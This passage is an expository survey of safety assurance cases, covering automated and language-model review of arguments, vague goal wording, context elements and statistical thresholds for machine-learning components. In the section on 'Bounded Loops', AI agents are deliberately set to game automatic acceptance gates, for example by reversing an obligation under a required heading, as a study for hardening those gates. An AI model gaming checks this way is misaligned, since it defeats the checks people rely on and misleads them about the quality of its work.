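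The method still relies on human judgement. In one example from Murphy and colleagues, a system must always reach a safe state after an alarm. A program called a model checker examines every possible run of a model of the system and finds no violation. The argument also needs two sub-goals: that the formula given to the checker correctly expresses the requirement, and that a clean result from the checker means there are no violations. Expert opinion supports both. More generally, Murphy and colleagues assume that someone can always decide, by hand or automatically, whether a piece of evidence is adequate for a goal. Their proof shows that the top goal follows if every step is sound and all the evidence is adequate, but it does not show that any particular test report is adequate.

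*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) uses the simpler format "Object O satisfies property P in environment E". The authors' software translates the whole case into a logic program, a set of facts and rules from which a solver tries to derive the top claim. If the solver cannot, the user can run the opposite query to get an explanation of what went wrong.

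The team, which includes Rushby, tested the method on an assurance case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone. It can run several kinds of check:

- **Consistency:** the solver looks for clashing claims, such as one that a system has no vulnerabilities and another that it has residual security risks.
- **Adequacy:** it looks for a required set of properties. For ArduCopter, the software had to meet its intent, be correct and be innocuous, and in a demonstration the solver reported that "innocuous" was missing.
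- **Completeness:** it checks that every object of a certain type has a certain property. One rule required every assessment of the drone to be complete, and the solver found that the security assessment lacked that property.

People have to write these rules. The solver finds a clash between "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks" only because someone has written a rule making the two incompatible. Evidence enters the program as a fact, so if an engineer wrongly records the security assessment as complete, the completeness check will pass.

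OntoGSN lets users run more administrative checks, such as finding the lowest goals in an argument that have no solution beneath them, or solutions that are more than 180 days old. This is useful for a case with hundreds of goals. But Bueno Momčilović and colleagues note that their software does not check the grammar or meaning of the statements. A rectangle containing only the topic "Model accuracy" would therefore pass as a goal.

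### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read goals in ordinary English, so nobody has to translate the argument into logic first. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested how well four language models could review GSN arguments. They gave each model text versions of four assurance cases, including cases for a pain-relief infusion pump, part of Baidu's self-driving software and an instant-messaging server. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is clear and complete enough to understand, and whether it withstands criticism.

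There were three kinds of prompt. The first described the task, the second added step-by-step instructions, and the third also included an example of a human review. The researchers ran every combination five times, which produced 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 960 reviews. A human assessor rated each review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was. The table gives the average of the three ratings.

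| Model | Task description only | With step-by-step instructions | With instructions and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Step-by-step instructions helped every model, while the example made little further difference. The best average rating, 1.95, went to a set of DeepSeek-R1 reviews. Averaged over the four criteria, these reviews scored about 1.2 for being informative and a worse 2.7 for being useful. They explained their points well, but many of the points were of limited help to someone trying to improve the argument.

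The models also graded the assurance cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average grades were fairly similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they did not agree on individual cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for agreement expected by chance, and found values from −0.16 to 0.15. A manufacturer could therefore get a different verdict by choosing a different model.

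The diagram for the infusion pump case used some labels twice, and in one review GPT-4.1 correctly listed all five duplicates. Two different goals had the label G3. One, "'Overinfusion' is mitigated", had no support beneath it, and DeepSeek-R1 reported this and suggested suitable evidence. The other, about underinfusion, did have support, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both goals lacked it. All four models sometimes missed unsupported goals and sometimes reported problems that did not exist.

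These results are hard to turn into a measure of reliability. The study had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so the share that the models found is unknown. Two assessors agreed on guidelines after rating a sample, but only one of them, who co-wrote the study, rated all 960 reviews. The models also date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and current ones may do much better.

A better model would still need access to the evidence. Yu and colleagues gave the models the text of each argument without the documents it cited, and the models often flagged those documents as problems because they didn't have them. A model can detect from the text alone that the goal about overinfusion has no support. A reviewer needs test results from the pump to find out whether it can deliver too much painkiller.

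## How vague goals fail, and how they are repaired

Suppose the safety case for the self-driving car contains the goal "The model finds every person in the test images from light rain". The model finds everyone in the drizzle images but misses one person in a steady shower. One reviewer considers the shower light rain and rejects the goal, while another doesn't and accepts it. Both trust the weather station's reading of 3 millimetres for that hour, but they still disagree about whether that is light rain.

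The shower is a *borderline case* because no further facts would settle whether its rain is light. Having such cases makes "light" a *vague term*. If the author defines light rain as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour, the shower no longer counts as light rain and the goal is true.

### Five faults in the wording of a goal

The wording guidance in SCSC's 2018 standard lists fourteen words as "essentially meaningless" unless the author defines them. Some concern time (early, late, timely, often), some concern what is usual (normal, abnormal, generally), and some express approval (appropriate, effective, easy, friendly, flexible). The last two are "approximate" and "envelope", which engineers use for the range of conditions a system can handle. An author who uses one of these words should add a context that gives its precise meaning "in verifiable terms". For example, defining normal conditions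 as "those the model was designed for" would not be enough, because nobody could check an image against that definition.

The list is best treated as a sample, since it omits "adequate" and "sufficient", which cause the same trouble. SCSC uses both in its factory press example, where the hazards are "sufficiently mitigated" and the design provides "adequate protection features".

An *ambiguous term* has two or more distinct readings, each of which may be precise. SCSC gives the example of a warning light that must flash "momentarily". A British reader expects one short flash, while an American may expect the light to flash in a moment. The author can repair an ambiguous term just by choosing a reading, but has to set a boundary to repair a vague one.

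Grammar can also make a sentence ambiguous. SCSC finds at least five readings of the claim "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe". Its subject could be:

- the functional requirements for the software
- the functional requirements for the system
- the system requirements that engineers have allocated to software
- the interface between the system and the software
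- the work of developing the requirements

The string of nouns before the verb causes the problem, since a reader can't tell which noun each word modifies. Small words such as "only" can also make a goal ambiguous. "The model only detects people at night" could mean that it fails to detect them by day, or that at night it detects people and nothing else. SCSC recommends putting "only" directly before the word it limits.

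A *blanket term* is a word that covers several different things. "Software" might refer to one application, everything running on an embedded computer, or computer programs in general. Blanket terms are especially risky in GSN because readers assume that a term keeps its meaning down a branch. Suppose the top of a branch concerns "the software" in the car's camera unit, which includes the program that prepares each image for the model. If the evidence at the bottom comes only from tests of the trained model, every goal may look well supported even though nobody has tested the image-preparation program. SCSC suggests adding a qualifier, such as "application software" at one level and "control software" at another.

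*Overstatement* is a different fault from vagueness, because an overstated goal can be clear but false. SCSC warns authors to think twice before using words like "all", "any" and "every". One of its examples is a top goal that all hazards have been mitigated, when engineers have mitigated only the major ones. The author could claim less, for example that engineers have mitigated every hazard in the hazard log, the project's list of known hazards. The argument then needs another goal, that the log is complete.

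*Understatement* can make a goal useless. SCSC gives the example "some hazards have been identified", which is true and easy to support but does little to make an argument convincing. It is also decidable, by checking the hazard log for at least one genuine entry. But it would be true even of a factory press whose engineers had found one hazard and overlooked twenty. A goal therefore has to help establish the goal above it, as well as being true or false.

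### Repairing a goal one change at a time

Real goals often have several of these faults at once. One example is "The model is sufficiently accurate in normal conditions". Suppose that after the mix-up over versions of the person detector, the manufacturer has chosen version 2, which scored better. The author can repair the goal with five changes, each of which removes at least one possible disagreement between reviewers.

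| Wording after the change | Disagreement the change removes |
|---|---|
| "Version 2 of the model is sufficiently accurate in normal conditions" | Whether the goal is about version 2, which found a person in 184 of 200 test images, or version 3, which found one in 171 |
| "Version 2 of the model finds enough of the people in normal conditions" | Whether "accurate" refers to accuracy, which was 96%, or recall, which was 92% |
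| "Version 2 of the model finds enough of the people in its operating domain" | Whether "normal" includes night: recall was 97% by day, but 92% for day and night together |
| "Version 2 of the model finds at least 90% of the people in its operating domain" | Whether 92% is enough |
| "Version 2 of the model finds the person in at least 90% of the test images from its operating domain that show one, taking all conditions together" | Whether the goal reports a test or predicts what will happen on the street, and whether the night images must reach 90% by themselves |

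If all 200 images come from the operating domain, the final goal is true. A reviewer may still think that a detector with 76% recall at night is not ready for use, but that is now an objection to the step from this goal to the one above it, or to the choice of 90%.

Some vagueness remains, but authors only have to remove it where a borderline case could change whether the goal is true. An image from dusk is a borderline case of both "day" and "night", but this cannot affect the goal, which counts day and night together. Sleet could affect it, because the operating domain includes rain but not snow, so the author needs a rule for sleet.

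### Repair by context

The repaired goal is about three times as long as the original, but SCSC advises keeping the text in each element brief. It calls an overfilled element an "essay in the box". The usual solution in GSN is to keep the goal short and put the definitions in attached context elements.

SCSC gives the example of a claim that contractors implemented a system in accordance with "Safety Principles A to E". Three terms need clarifying, so the writer of the argument attaches three contexts. Two refer to documents, one describing the implementation work and the other containing the principles. The third is a sentence naming the contractors as BTR Construction. Terms that both writer and reader already understand need no definition.

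Evidence and unsupported claims do not belong in a context. If the goal is that a system fails less than once in a million years, a fault tree supporting that figure belongs in a solution, and the statement that the system has no common-mode failures should be an assumption. SCSC includes both examples because people writing safety arguments often put such material in contexts.

But what does an author assert by attaching a context to a goal? In an example from the GSN standard, a context labelled "Control System Definition" is attached to the goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate". Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, distinguishes three readings:

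1. The author asserts that the system in operation matches the definition. This is a claim, which a reviewer has to check.
2. The author is identifying the system that the argument is about. This is a clarification, which is neither true nor false.
3. The author is naming a document where the reader can find details. The effect on the argument is unclear, because a reader might look up anything in it.

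Graydon rules out the first reading because the GSN standard forbids using a context to support a claim, but he finds the other two plausible. However, a method for writing safety arguments that he had published with Hawkins, Kelly and Knight in 2011 treated contexts much more like claims. In that method, attaching a list of credible hazards to an argument meant claiming that the list was complete and correct.

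The difference could be dangerous when several people divide up a review. Graydon imagines that reviewer A takes the hazard list as an explanation of the words "hazard list", so sees nothing to check. Reviewer B, working further down the argument, takes it as a claim that the list is complete and assumes that A has checked it. Neither checks it, and the system could go into service with a significant hazard that nobody has dealt with.

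Graydon proposes allowing contexts only as definitions, in the form "X : Y". Reviewers should judge the argument as though Y replaced X wherever X appears. An author may not give a term two definitions in the same part of the argument, or define it directly or indirectly in terms of itself. Claims about the definitions must become goals or other elements that a reviewer will check. When Graydon rewrites an argument about an insulin pump this way, he adds the goal "Hazard log contains all credible hazards", so anyone who doubts that the log is complete knows where to look for the support.

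Graydon also warns against loaded language, where a term's everyday meaning obscures its definition. An author could attach the context "Normal conditions : dry streets in daylight" to the goal about the person detector. This definition would be precise, and the goal might well be true, but someone skimming the argument would think the detector works on an ordinary wet evening. He recommends marking defined terms visibly, for example with italics or a different colour.

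Graydon accepts that under his proposal authors may have to write longer elements or attach several contexts where one would have done. He also had few published arguments to check for other uses of context that his rules would prevent. SCSC did not adopt the proposal in its 2018 standard. That standard still allows a context to be a bare reference to a document, and it describes a contextual statement as making "an assertion". Teams that use GSN would therefore do well to agree on one reading of context before they divide up a review.

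### Repair by a controlled vocabulary

A context defines a term for one part of one argument. This may not be enough when a car's brakes, sensors and software come from different companies, each with its own terminology. *The Use of Controlled Vocabularies and Structured Expressions*, by Attwood, Conmy and Kelly, proposes a shared dictionary written in the format of OMG's business vocabulary standard. Every term used in a formal definition must have its own entry. The dictionary also lists the relationships that can hold between things, such as "safety measure mitigates fault". Filling in a particular measure and fault produces a statement that is either true or false.

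Attwood and colleagues show why a list of separate definitions would not be enough. Suppose a company has developed software to SIL 4 under the industrial standard IEC 61508 and wants to reuse it in an aircraft. The older aviation guidelines, DO-178B, grade software by "design assurance level", or DAL. Translating "SIL 4" as "DAL A" would change what the claim is about, even though both grade how critical the software is. A SIL applies to a safety function, which is something the system does, whereas a DAL applies to a piece of software, and the researchers' model of DO-178B links no functions to it. The dictionary shows this difference because it records how each term relates to the others.

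The main example is an anti-lock braking system, which prevents a car's wheels from locking and skidding. A bug could make the software calculate the wrong brake pressure. The author uses the dictionary and a template to write the goal "ABS processor calculation bug is adequately mitigated by range detection", and adds that this "partially addresses" the hazard of an uncontrolled skid.

The dictionary has entries for the fault, the safety measure and mitigation, so a reader should know exactly what the goal is about. It has no entry for "adequately", which the goal's author has to add. Attwood and colleagues acknowledge that this word makes the claim subjective, but they think the argument requires it, and they leave the treatment of subjective claims to future work. "Partially addresses" is also too weak, since it would be true of a measure that prevented one skid in a thousand. A controlled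 vocabulary is therefore a good remedy for ambiguity and blanket terms, but the goal's author still has to decide how much mitigation is enough.

### Leaving "safe" undefined

SCSC makes an exception to its advice on definitions for the top goal "System X is safe". The author should use a context to identify System X but can leave "safe" undefined, because the argument below the goal defines it. The factory press argument treats "acceptably safe" the same way.

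Any definition of "safe" short enough to fit in a context would probably use another vague phrase, such as "free from unacceptable risk". A full definition would have to list the hazards and explain how far engineers must reduce each one, which the goals in the argument already do. Goals also state these requirements more openly, because each goal needs support and a reviewer can challenge it, whereas a reviewer may accept a definition without much thought. For example, someone who thinks that a safe press must also be quiet can point out that no goal mentions noise.

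According to SCSC, "safe" is defined by "whatever argument is put forward" for the top goal, which may be circular. Taken literally, this would let any manufacturer meet the goal, whether it had considered three hazards or thirty, because its own argument would define "safe".

SCSC also says the goal structure's purpose is "to argue the meaning" of "safe", which suggests a more sensible reading. People already have some idea of what "safe" means, even if they can't define it exactly. They would not call a press safe if it regularly threw metal at its operators. The author proposes a more exact account of safety for this press, and the reviewer can reject it if it omits something everyone considers part of safety. On this reading the argument can fail, so it isn't circular. But the reviewer has to rely on an unwritten understanding of "safe", and two reviewers may understand it differently.

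In his insulin pump example, Graydon avoids the problem by using a context to define "adequately safe" as satisfying the definition in a relevant standard or guidance document. Because the manufacturer did not write that definition, the argument might fail to meet it. This works only if a suitable document exists, and the document may itself be vague. In the same example, a hazard is "adequately managed" if its risk is "ALARP", as low as reasonably practicable, and people can disagree about what is reasonable.

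Whichever approach an author prefers, the exception for vague goals cannot extend to goals supported directly by evidence. If "The test data are adequate" is supported only by a test report, no lower goals define "adequate".

### When the precise goal is easier to meet

A more serious drawback of precision is that the author may replace a vague but important goal with one that is clear and easy to check but much less demanding. *Bounded Loops* (2026), by Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, gives some unusually plain examples. It describes software that keeps an AI agent working on a task until a separate automatic check, called a gate, accepts the result. The researchers wanted each gate to apply a fixed rule, so they had to turn requirements that sound like matters of judgement into checks a program could compute.

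| Requirement | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| The objective is measurable | It has a numerical target, a unit and a deadline written as a date |
| The prose is readable | Sentences have an average of 25 words or fewer |
| The runbook (operating instructions) is complete | Seven headings are present, each with some content beneath it |
| The privacy policy is complete | Six required phrases appear in the text |

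The readability check passes a page of random words if it has enough full stops, and fails a clear page if its sentences average 26 words. Bhardwaj and colleagues admit that the check is "a proxy and nothing more". They added the condition about content to the runbook check after an earlier version accepted a runbook with all seven headings and nothing under any of them.

Five AI agents were given the stated purpose of a task and an acceptable piece of work, but not the gate's code, to find more failures of this kind. The agents had to change the work so that it still met the letter of the requirement but defeated its purpose. Their 38 edits exposed 16 defects in the gates. One trick was to keep a required heading in a non-disclosure agreement but reverse the obligation beneath it. Another was to delete an item that broke the rules instead of correcting it, so that everything left in the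 file complied.

After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the gates, they accepted none of the 209 defective pieces of work in the full test set. The researchers then introduced new kinds of defect without changing the gates, which accepted 23.3% of the work with these defects. Making a check more precise each time someone finds a way round it therefore doesn't guarantee that it will block the next attempt.

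Bhardwaj and colleagues defend the checks by arguing that they still involve judgement, but that people should exercise it when they write the check and record their decision once, where others can audit it. If someone instead judged afresh whether each draft was readable, the standard could change between attempts without a record. They also found that people gave up on precise checks too easily. They had set aside four of the agents' tricks as impossible for a program to detect, but when they tried to write the checks, they found that a program could detect all four. For example, it could catch an invented version number by looking it up in a list of real versions.

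This is a good defence of writing checks down, but it does not show that a particular check measures the right thing. An auditor can easily tell whether the 25-word limit has been met, but might reasonably conclude that the limit has little to do with readability.

A safety case can handle this better than an automatic check alone, because the author can keep the original goal and put the precise one beneath it. If "The prose is readable" stays in the diagram as the parent of "Sentences have an average of 25 words or fewer", a reviewer can see the step between them and reject it, whereas deleting the parent hides the weak step. Likewise, the person detector's goal about 90% of the test images should support a goal about finding people on the road, not replace it.

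### What "accurate" means for a copy of UK airspace

In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) keep a vague top goal in their assurance case for air traffic control and work down from it. The goal is that their "digital twin" of UK airspace has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". The twin is a virtual copy, built from real flight data, that they use to predict how aircraft will move. The Alan Turing Institute and NATS, the main UK provider of air traffic services, are developing it with the University of Exeter to train and test AI systems that direct aircraft.

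The team attaches six contexts to the goal, which set the twin's scope and define the main terms. The twin covers the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, and excludes military and police flights unless they affect civil traffic. Its intended use is to estimate what would happen if an AI system gave an aircraft a particular instruction. Accuracy is how closely the twin matches the true data, and fidelity is how realistically it represents the airspace. The team leaves "sufficient" to be defined by the argument below, much as SCSC does with "safe".

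Keane and colleagues then separate several things that "accurate" might mean. A simulated aircraft could be in the wrong place because the flight data were wrong, because the twin stores positions only every six seconds, or because it predicted the flight badly. They therefore compare the data with the real world, replayed flights with the data, and predictions with the replayed flights. These comparisons form three branches of the argument, and a fourth concerns the AI systems that use the twin. The four branches contain eleven main claims, with more detailed ones below them.

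For predictions, the team measures how far the simulated aircraft is from its real position along its path, to either side of it, and in height. It measures these errors six seconds ahead and over the time from one air traffic instruction to the next. The average errors must be smaller, by a statistically significant margin, than those of BADA, the model the industry normally uses. There are separate claims for climbing and descending aircraft and for each aircraft type, since a good overall average could hide poor predictions for one type. Claims this specific can clearly turn out to be false. Beating BADA is only a minimum, because predictions better than BADA's might still not be good enough for training.

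The twin can also use a language model to invent traffic for training exercises. The team set a pass mark of 100% on tests that check whether the invented traffic matches the request, for example in the number of aircraft. GPT-5 met it after an automatic process pointed out its mistakes and let it try again.

Other parts of the case are less finished. Ten of the eleven main claims still contain the word "sufficient", which is defined only further down in the case and sometimes not yet defined at all. One claim is that the twin reproduces the natural variation among descending Boeing 737-800s, which differ in weight and in how their pilots fly them. Keane and colleagues used two measures of the gap between the simulated and real airspeeds. One of them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, was about 0.15 on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones.

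They set no value at which the twin would fail, because BADA predicts only one path for each descent, which leaves them nothing to compare with. For now they judge the twin by whether the distributions look similar and whether their own model is improving. They do not yet claim to have assured the twin, and describe the case as a map of the evidence they need and the thresholds it must meet. For the descending 737s they have the evidence but no threshold, so nobody can say whether 0.15 supports the claim or counts against it.

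## Accuracy thresholds as goals

A goal about a model's performance usually contains a minimum score. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, an early version of the method that Paterson and colleagues published in a journal in 2025. In their example, a component must identify any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". This is ambiguous as a goal, even though the number makes it look precise.

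"Accuracy" may have its technical meaning, in which a correct "no person" for an empty street counts as much as finding a pedestrian. Or the goal may be about recall, meaning that the model finds at least 93% of the people present. The words "any person" suggest recall, but Hawkins and colleagues give classification accuracy as an example of a performance metric, so both readings are reasonable.

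The difference matters most when few frames contain a person. Suppose a camera records 1,000 frames and 50 of them contain a person. A model that always answers "no person" is right on the other 950 frames, so its accuracy is 0.95, which is above the threshold, but its recall is zero. Raising the threshold to 0.96 would exclude this model, but a model that detected the person in only 10 of those 50 frames and raised no false alarms would still pass.

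### Errors that differ in harm

Accuracy counts every error equally, but some errors are much more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that it is less dangerous for a car to mistake a 40 mph sign for a 30 mph sign than for a 70 mph sign. They also warn that developers can rarely judge a component by a single measure. Relying too heavily on one tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways.

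The author can fix this by setting a separate goal for each kind of error. The person detector needs a goal that limits false alarms as well as a recall goal, because a model that always answered "person" would have perfect recall, but the car would never move. The two goals conflict because letting a model answer "person" on weaker evidence usually helps it find more people but also causes more false alarms.

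Paterson and colleagues set three requirements of this kind for a stop-sign detector. It must detect a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. The probability of reporting a sign that isn't there must be below 1% in each frame, and the reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one. They translate all three into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit the signs.

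A reviewer who sees only a score of 0.90 can't tell whether false alarms are below 1%. Paterson and colleagues accept that the developer must show the chosen score guarantees all three original requirements. Keeping those requirements as goals and testing each one would be simpler.

The harm an error does also depends on where it happens. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues contrast missing a pedestrian on the pavement with missing one in the path of the car. An author can allow for this by counting only the people the car could hit, just as Paterson and colleagues count only signs on the planned path.

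### What the goal has to specify

To make the 0.93 goal decidable, its author has to settle seven things. The entries in the table are for the person detector.

| Item | Entry | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 2 | The test report might be about version 3 |
| Metric | Accuracy, with separate goals for recall and false alarms | A model that finds nobody might pass |
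| Unit counted | One image from each video clip | Fifty nearly identical frames might count as fifty successes |
| Data | The 1,000 images in a named verification set | The manufacturer might report its best result from several sets |
| Conditions | City streets, day and night, dry or raining, people within 50 metres | Reviewers might disagree about whether a distant pedestrian counts |
| Threshold | At least 0.93 | Reviewers might disagree about whether 0.92 is enough |
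| Statistical confidence level | 95%, one-sided, by the exact binomial method | A lucky result on a few images might pass |

It is easy to overlook whether an accuracy figure counts frames or pedestrians. A pedestrian who is in view for two seconds appears in 20 frames if the camera takes ten a second. A model that detects a person in 93% of such frames may detect every pedestrian in most frames and miss each one in a few, or it may miss 7% of pedestrians completely, which is far more dangerous.

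Shahbeigi and colleagues use a similar list as a template for safety requirements on components that contain machine learning. It covers the context, any further condition, the metric, the acceptance criterion, the number of inputs to judge together, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence. It omits the model version and dataset because a requirement applies to whatever model the developers eventually build. A goal is a claim that a particular model meets the requirement, so its author has to add both.

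### Accuracy on the test set and in the operating domain

Even with these details, the author could be making either of two claims:

- **The test-set goal:** "Version 2's accuracy on the 1,000 verification images is at least 0.93."
- **The domain goal:** "Version 2's accuracy over its operating domain is at least 0.93."

Anyone who has the images, their labels and the model's answers can check whether the test-set goal is true by counting the correct answers. Pedestrians' safety depends on the domain goal, which also covers images that the camera has not taken yet, so the manufacturer has to infer whether it is true.

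Paterson and colleagues separate two claims in their template for this part of a safety case. The upper goal states that the model satisfies the requirement, and a lower one states that it does so "when using the test data". Another goal states that the test data are good enough to verify the intent of the requirement, and this goal needs its own argument.

Accuracy over an operating domain depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Pai (2025), an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, gives a definition in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. The model's probability of failure is

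Σ 1(x) · Pr(x),

where the sum covers every possible input x, Pr(x) is the probability of meeting x, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The same model can therefore have a different accuracy in another city, or in another season, without any change to its software.

Version 2's overall recall of 92%, for example, came from a test in which a quarter of the people appeared at night. Its recall was 97% by day and 76% at night. If 40% of the people the car meets on the road are out at night, the estimate becomes

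0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 76% ≈ 89%.

The goal "the model finds at least 90% of the people in the test images" would be true, but the same goal for people on the road would probably be false.

### How far a test score can be trusted

Suppose, though, that the 1,000 verification images are a fair sample of the operating domain, and that version 2 answers 940 of them correctly. The test-set goal is true, because 0.94 is more than 0.93. But a model with an accuracy of only 0.929 over the domain could also get 940 right with a little luck.

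Statisticians account for luck by calculating a lower bound on accuracy. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method finds the accuracy at which a model would get 940 or more answers right in only 5% of such tests. This is the one-sided 95% lower bound, and here it is about 0.926. Because the bound is below 0.93, the result does not support the domain goal at that confidence level, though it doesn't show that the goal is false. With 950 correct answers, the bound would be about 0.937, and the result would support the goal.

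| Correct answers | Accuracy on the test set | 95% lower bound for the domain |
|---|---|---|
| 94 of 100 | 0.940 | 0.885 |
| 940 of 1,000 | 0.940 | 0.926 |
| 943 of 1,000 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| 950 of 1,000 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| 9,400 of 10,000 | 0.940 | 0.936 |

A score of 0.94 is good enough with 10,000 images but not with 1,000, where the model needs at least 944 correct answers.

The author should state the method as well as the confidence level, because methods can give different results near the threshold. For 943 correct answers, a common shortcut that treats the score as if it followed a bell curve gives a bound of 0.931, just above the threshold, while the exact method gives 0.929, just below it. A manufacturer that chose its method after seeing the result could therefore decide whether the goal was met.

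The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If testers drew many samples and calculated a bound from each, at most 5% of the bounds would be above the model's true accuracy. The 95% is not the probability that the domain goal is true, which would be a degree of belief.

The argument is clearest when the domain goal is left as it is and the statistical confidence level appears in a separate claim beneath it. "The 95% lower bound on version 2's accuracy is at least 0.93" is a claim about a calculation, which anyone can check from the test results. It could be true even if the accuracy over the domain were 0.92, so it is not equivalent to the domain goal.

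### The assumptions behind the bound

The calculation assumes that each image is an independent random draw from the operating domain and is correctly labelled. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) treat such assumptions as claims that need evidence: the developers did not use the data to build the model, the inputs are representative of the operating domain, and the labels are correct. They add that data from most real projects do not fully meet these conditions.

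Paterson and colleagues want verification data to contain more than the usual share of difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light, so the data is not a random sample. This is a good way to find faults, but the overall score does not estimate accuracy over the domain, because easy cases are more common on the road than in the data. The manufacturer can calculate a separate result for each condition and weight it by how often the condition occurs, or keep a random sample for estimating accuracy and a harder set for finding faults.

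Images from the same video clip are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 images come from 20 clips of 50 frames each, and the model gets every frame right in 19 clips and every frame wrong in the other. It then has 950 correct answers, and treating the frames as independent gives the lower bound of 0.937. But the frames within a clip are nearly identical, so the test is effectively 20 trials with one failure, which gives a lower bound of 0.784.

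Wrong labels in the test data can greatly reduce the number of errors a component may make and still meet its accuracy target. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a test must show with 99.99% confidence that a component misses no more than 2 in 1,000 stop signs. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, the component would meet this target with fewer than 149 misses. If 1 in 1,000 labels may be wrong, and each wrong label may be hiding a miss, it would need fewer than 64.

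The method also accounts for the car leaving its operating domain, for instance by crossing from Germany into France, where nobody has tested the component. The pessimistic assumption is that the component always fails there. If 0.05% of its use is outside the domain, the permitted miss rate inside falls from 0.2% to about 0.15%. Poor data make the target harder to meet, which gives the manufacturer a reason to improve them. But the figures for wrong labels and for use outside the domain are estimates, and the second relies partly on expert opinion.

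### Tests without a single failure

For a very low failure rate, the simplest evidence is a series of tests with no failures at all. Suppose the goal is that a component fails on at most 1 in 1,000 occasions. If its failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, it would pass one test with probability 0.999 and n independent tests in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. To support the goal at a 95% statistical confidence level, the testers need enough tests to bring that probability down to 5%:

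0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

They therefore need 2,995 tests without a failure. Dividing three by the failure rate gives approximately this number. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 tests.

The testers have to choose a plan in advance. If they plan to run 2,995 tests, see one failure, and carry on to 4,740, they give the component a second chance to pass. A component with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

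Good components can fail this test too. A component with a failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of what the goal allows, has about a 37% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. The manufacturer can improve those odds by running more tests and allowing a few failures.

This arithmetic makes direct testing impractical for very strict thresholds. In the case study by Shahbeigi and colleagues, the top requirement is that a car stays within its safe area on a motorway, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Supporting this requirement by driving alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving for one car. Engineers therefore divide such a requirement among the parts of the system and test the parts against less strict thresholds.

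### Where the threshold comes from

Hawkins and colleagues use the figure of 0.93 only to illustrate a performance requirement and do not derive it. They suggest taking criteria for acceptable risk from an existing system, safety standards, or people who know the setting well. For a model that screens X-rays for cancer, developers would consider how well human experts do the same job and how closely a clinician will check the model's answers.

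These sources apply to the whole system, so someone still has to convert them into a score for the model. Pai does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pai starts with a *quantitative safety objective*, an upper limit on the average probability of a harmful event. Aviation guidance allows a failure with minor effects about once in 1,000 flight hours. A failure of this system counts as minor because the pilots are also looking out for signs.

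An earlier safety assessment used a fault tree to divide this allowance for missed signs among the system's parts. Pai uses one of those shares, 4 in 10,000 flights. An average flight passes two such signs, so halving the share gives a limit of 2 misses per 10,000 signs.

The camera supplies 12 images of each sign while there is still time to stop, and the software confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least six. The system therefore misses a sign only if the model misses it in seven or more images. If the model misses a sign in any one image with probability p, and the images are independent, the probability of missing the sign altogether is

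Σ (12 choose i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12.

The system misses 2 signs in 10,000 when p, the model's miss rate per image, is about 0.124, or roughly one image in eight. Without the derivation, a reviewer might reasonably think that rate was carelessly high.

Pai then requires a miss rate of at most 0.124 over the operating domain and at most 0.1 in the test. The test limit is stricter to allow for sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, 26,393 independent samples are enough to keep the chance of a sampling error above 0.012, half the gap between the limits, to 1 in 1,000. The inequality holds for any distribution of inputs, so this number is conservative, and Pai notes that other methods might need fewer samples.

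The assumption that the 12 images are independent is weak because they come from one video of one sign. Glare that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next. At the extreme, the model would miss the sign in either all 12 images or none. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, it would then miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent but defends assuming independence when setting requirements. Engineers must then verify the component on realistic sequences and against every requirement, including the original 2 in 10,000. This precaution is sensible, but it means that meeting the limit of 0.1 per image does not establish that the system will detect enough signs, so the safety case also needs a goal about whole signs. Supporting that goal at a 95% statistical confidence level would take almost 15,000 approaches to a sign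 without a miss.

The threshold can depend on the mathematics even when people make similar assumptions. According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues used a different probability distribution in an earlier analysis of the braking system, required five detections to confirm a sign, and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image. Under Pai's formula, a system with that detection rule and miss rate would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

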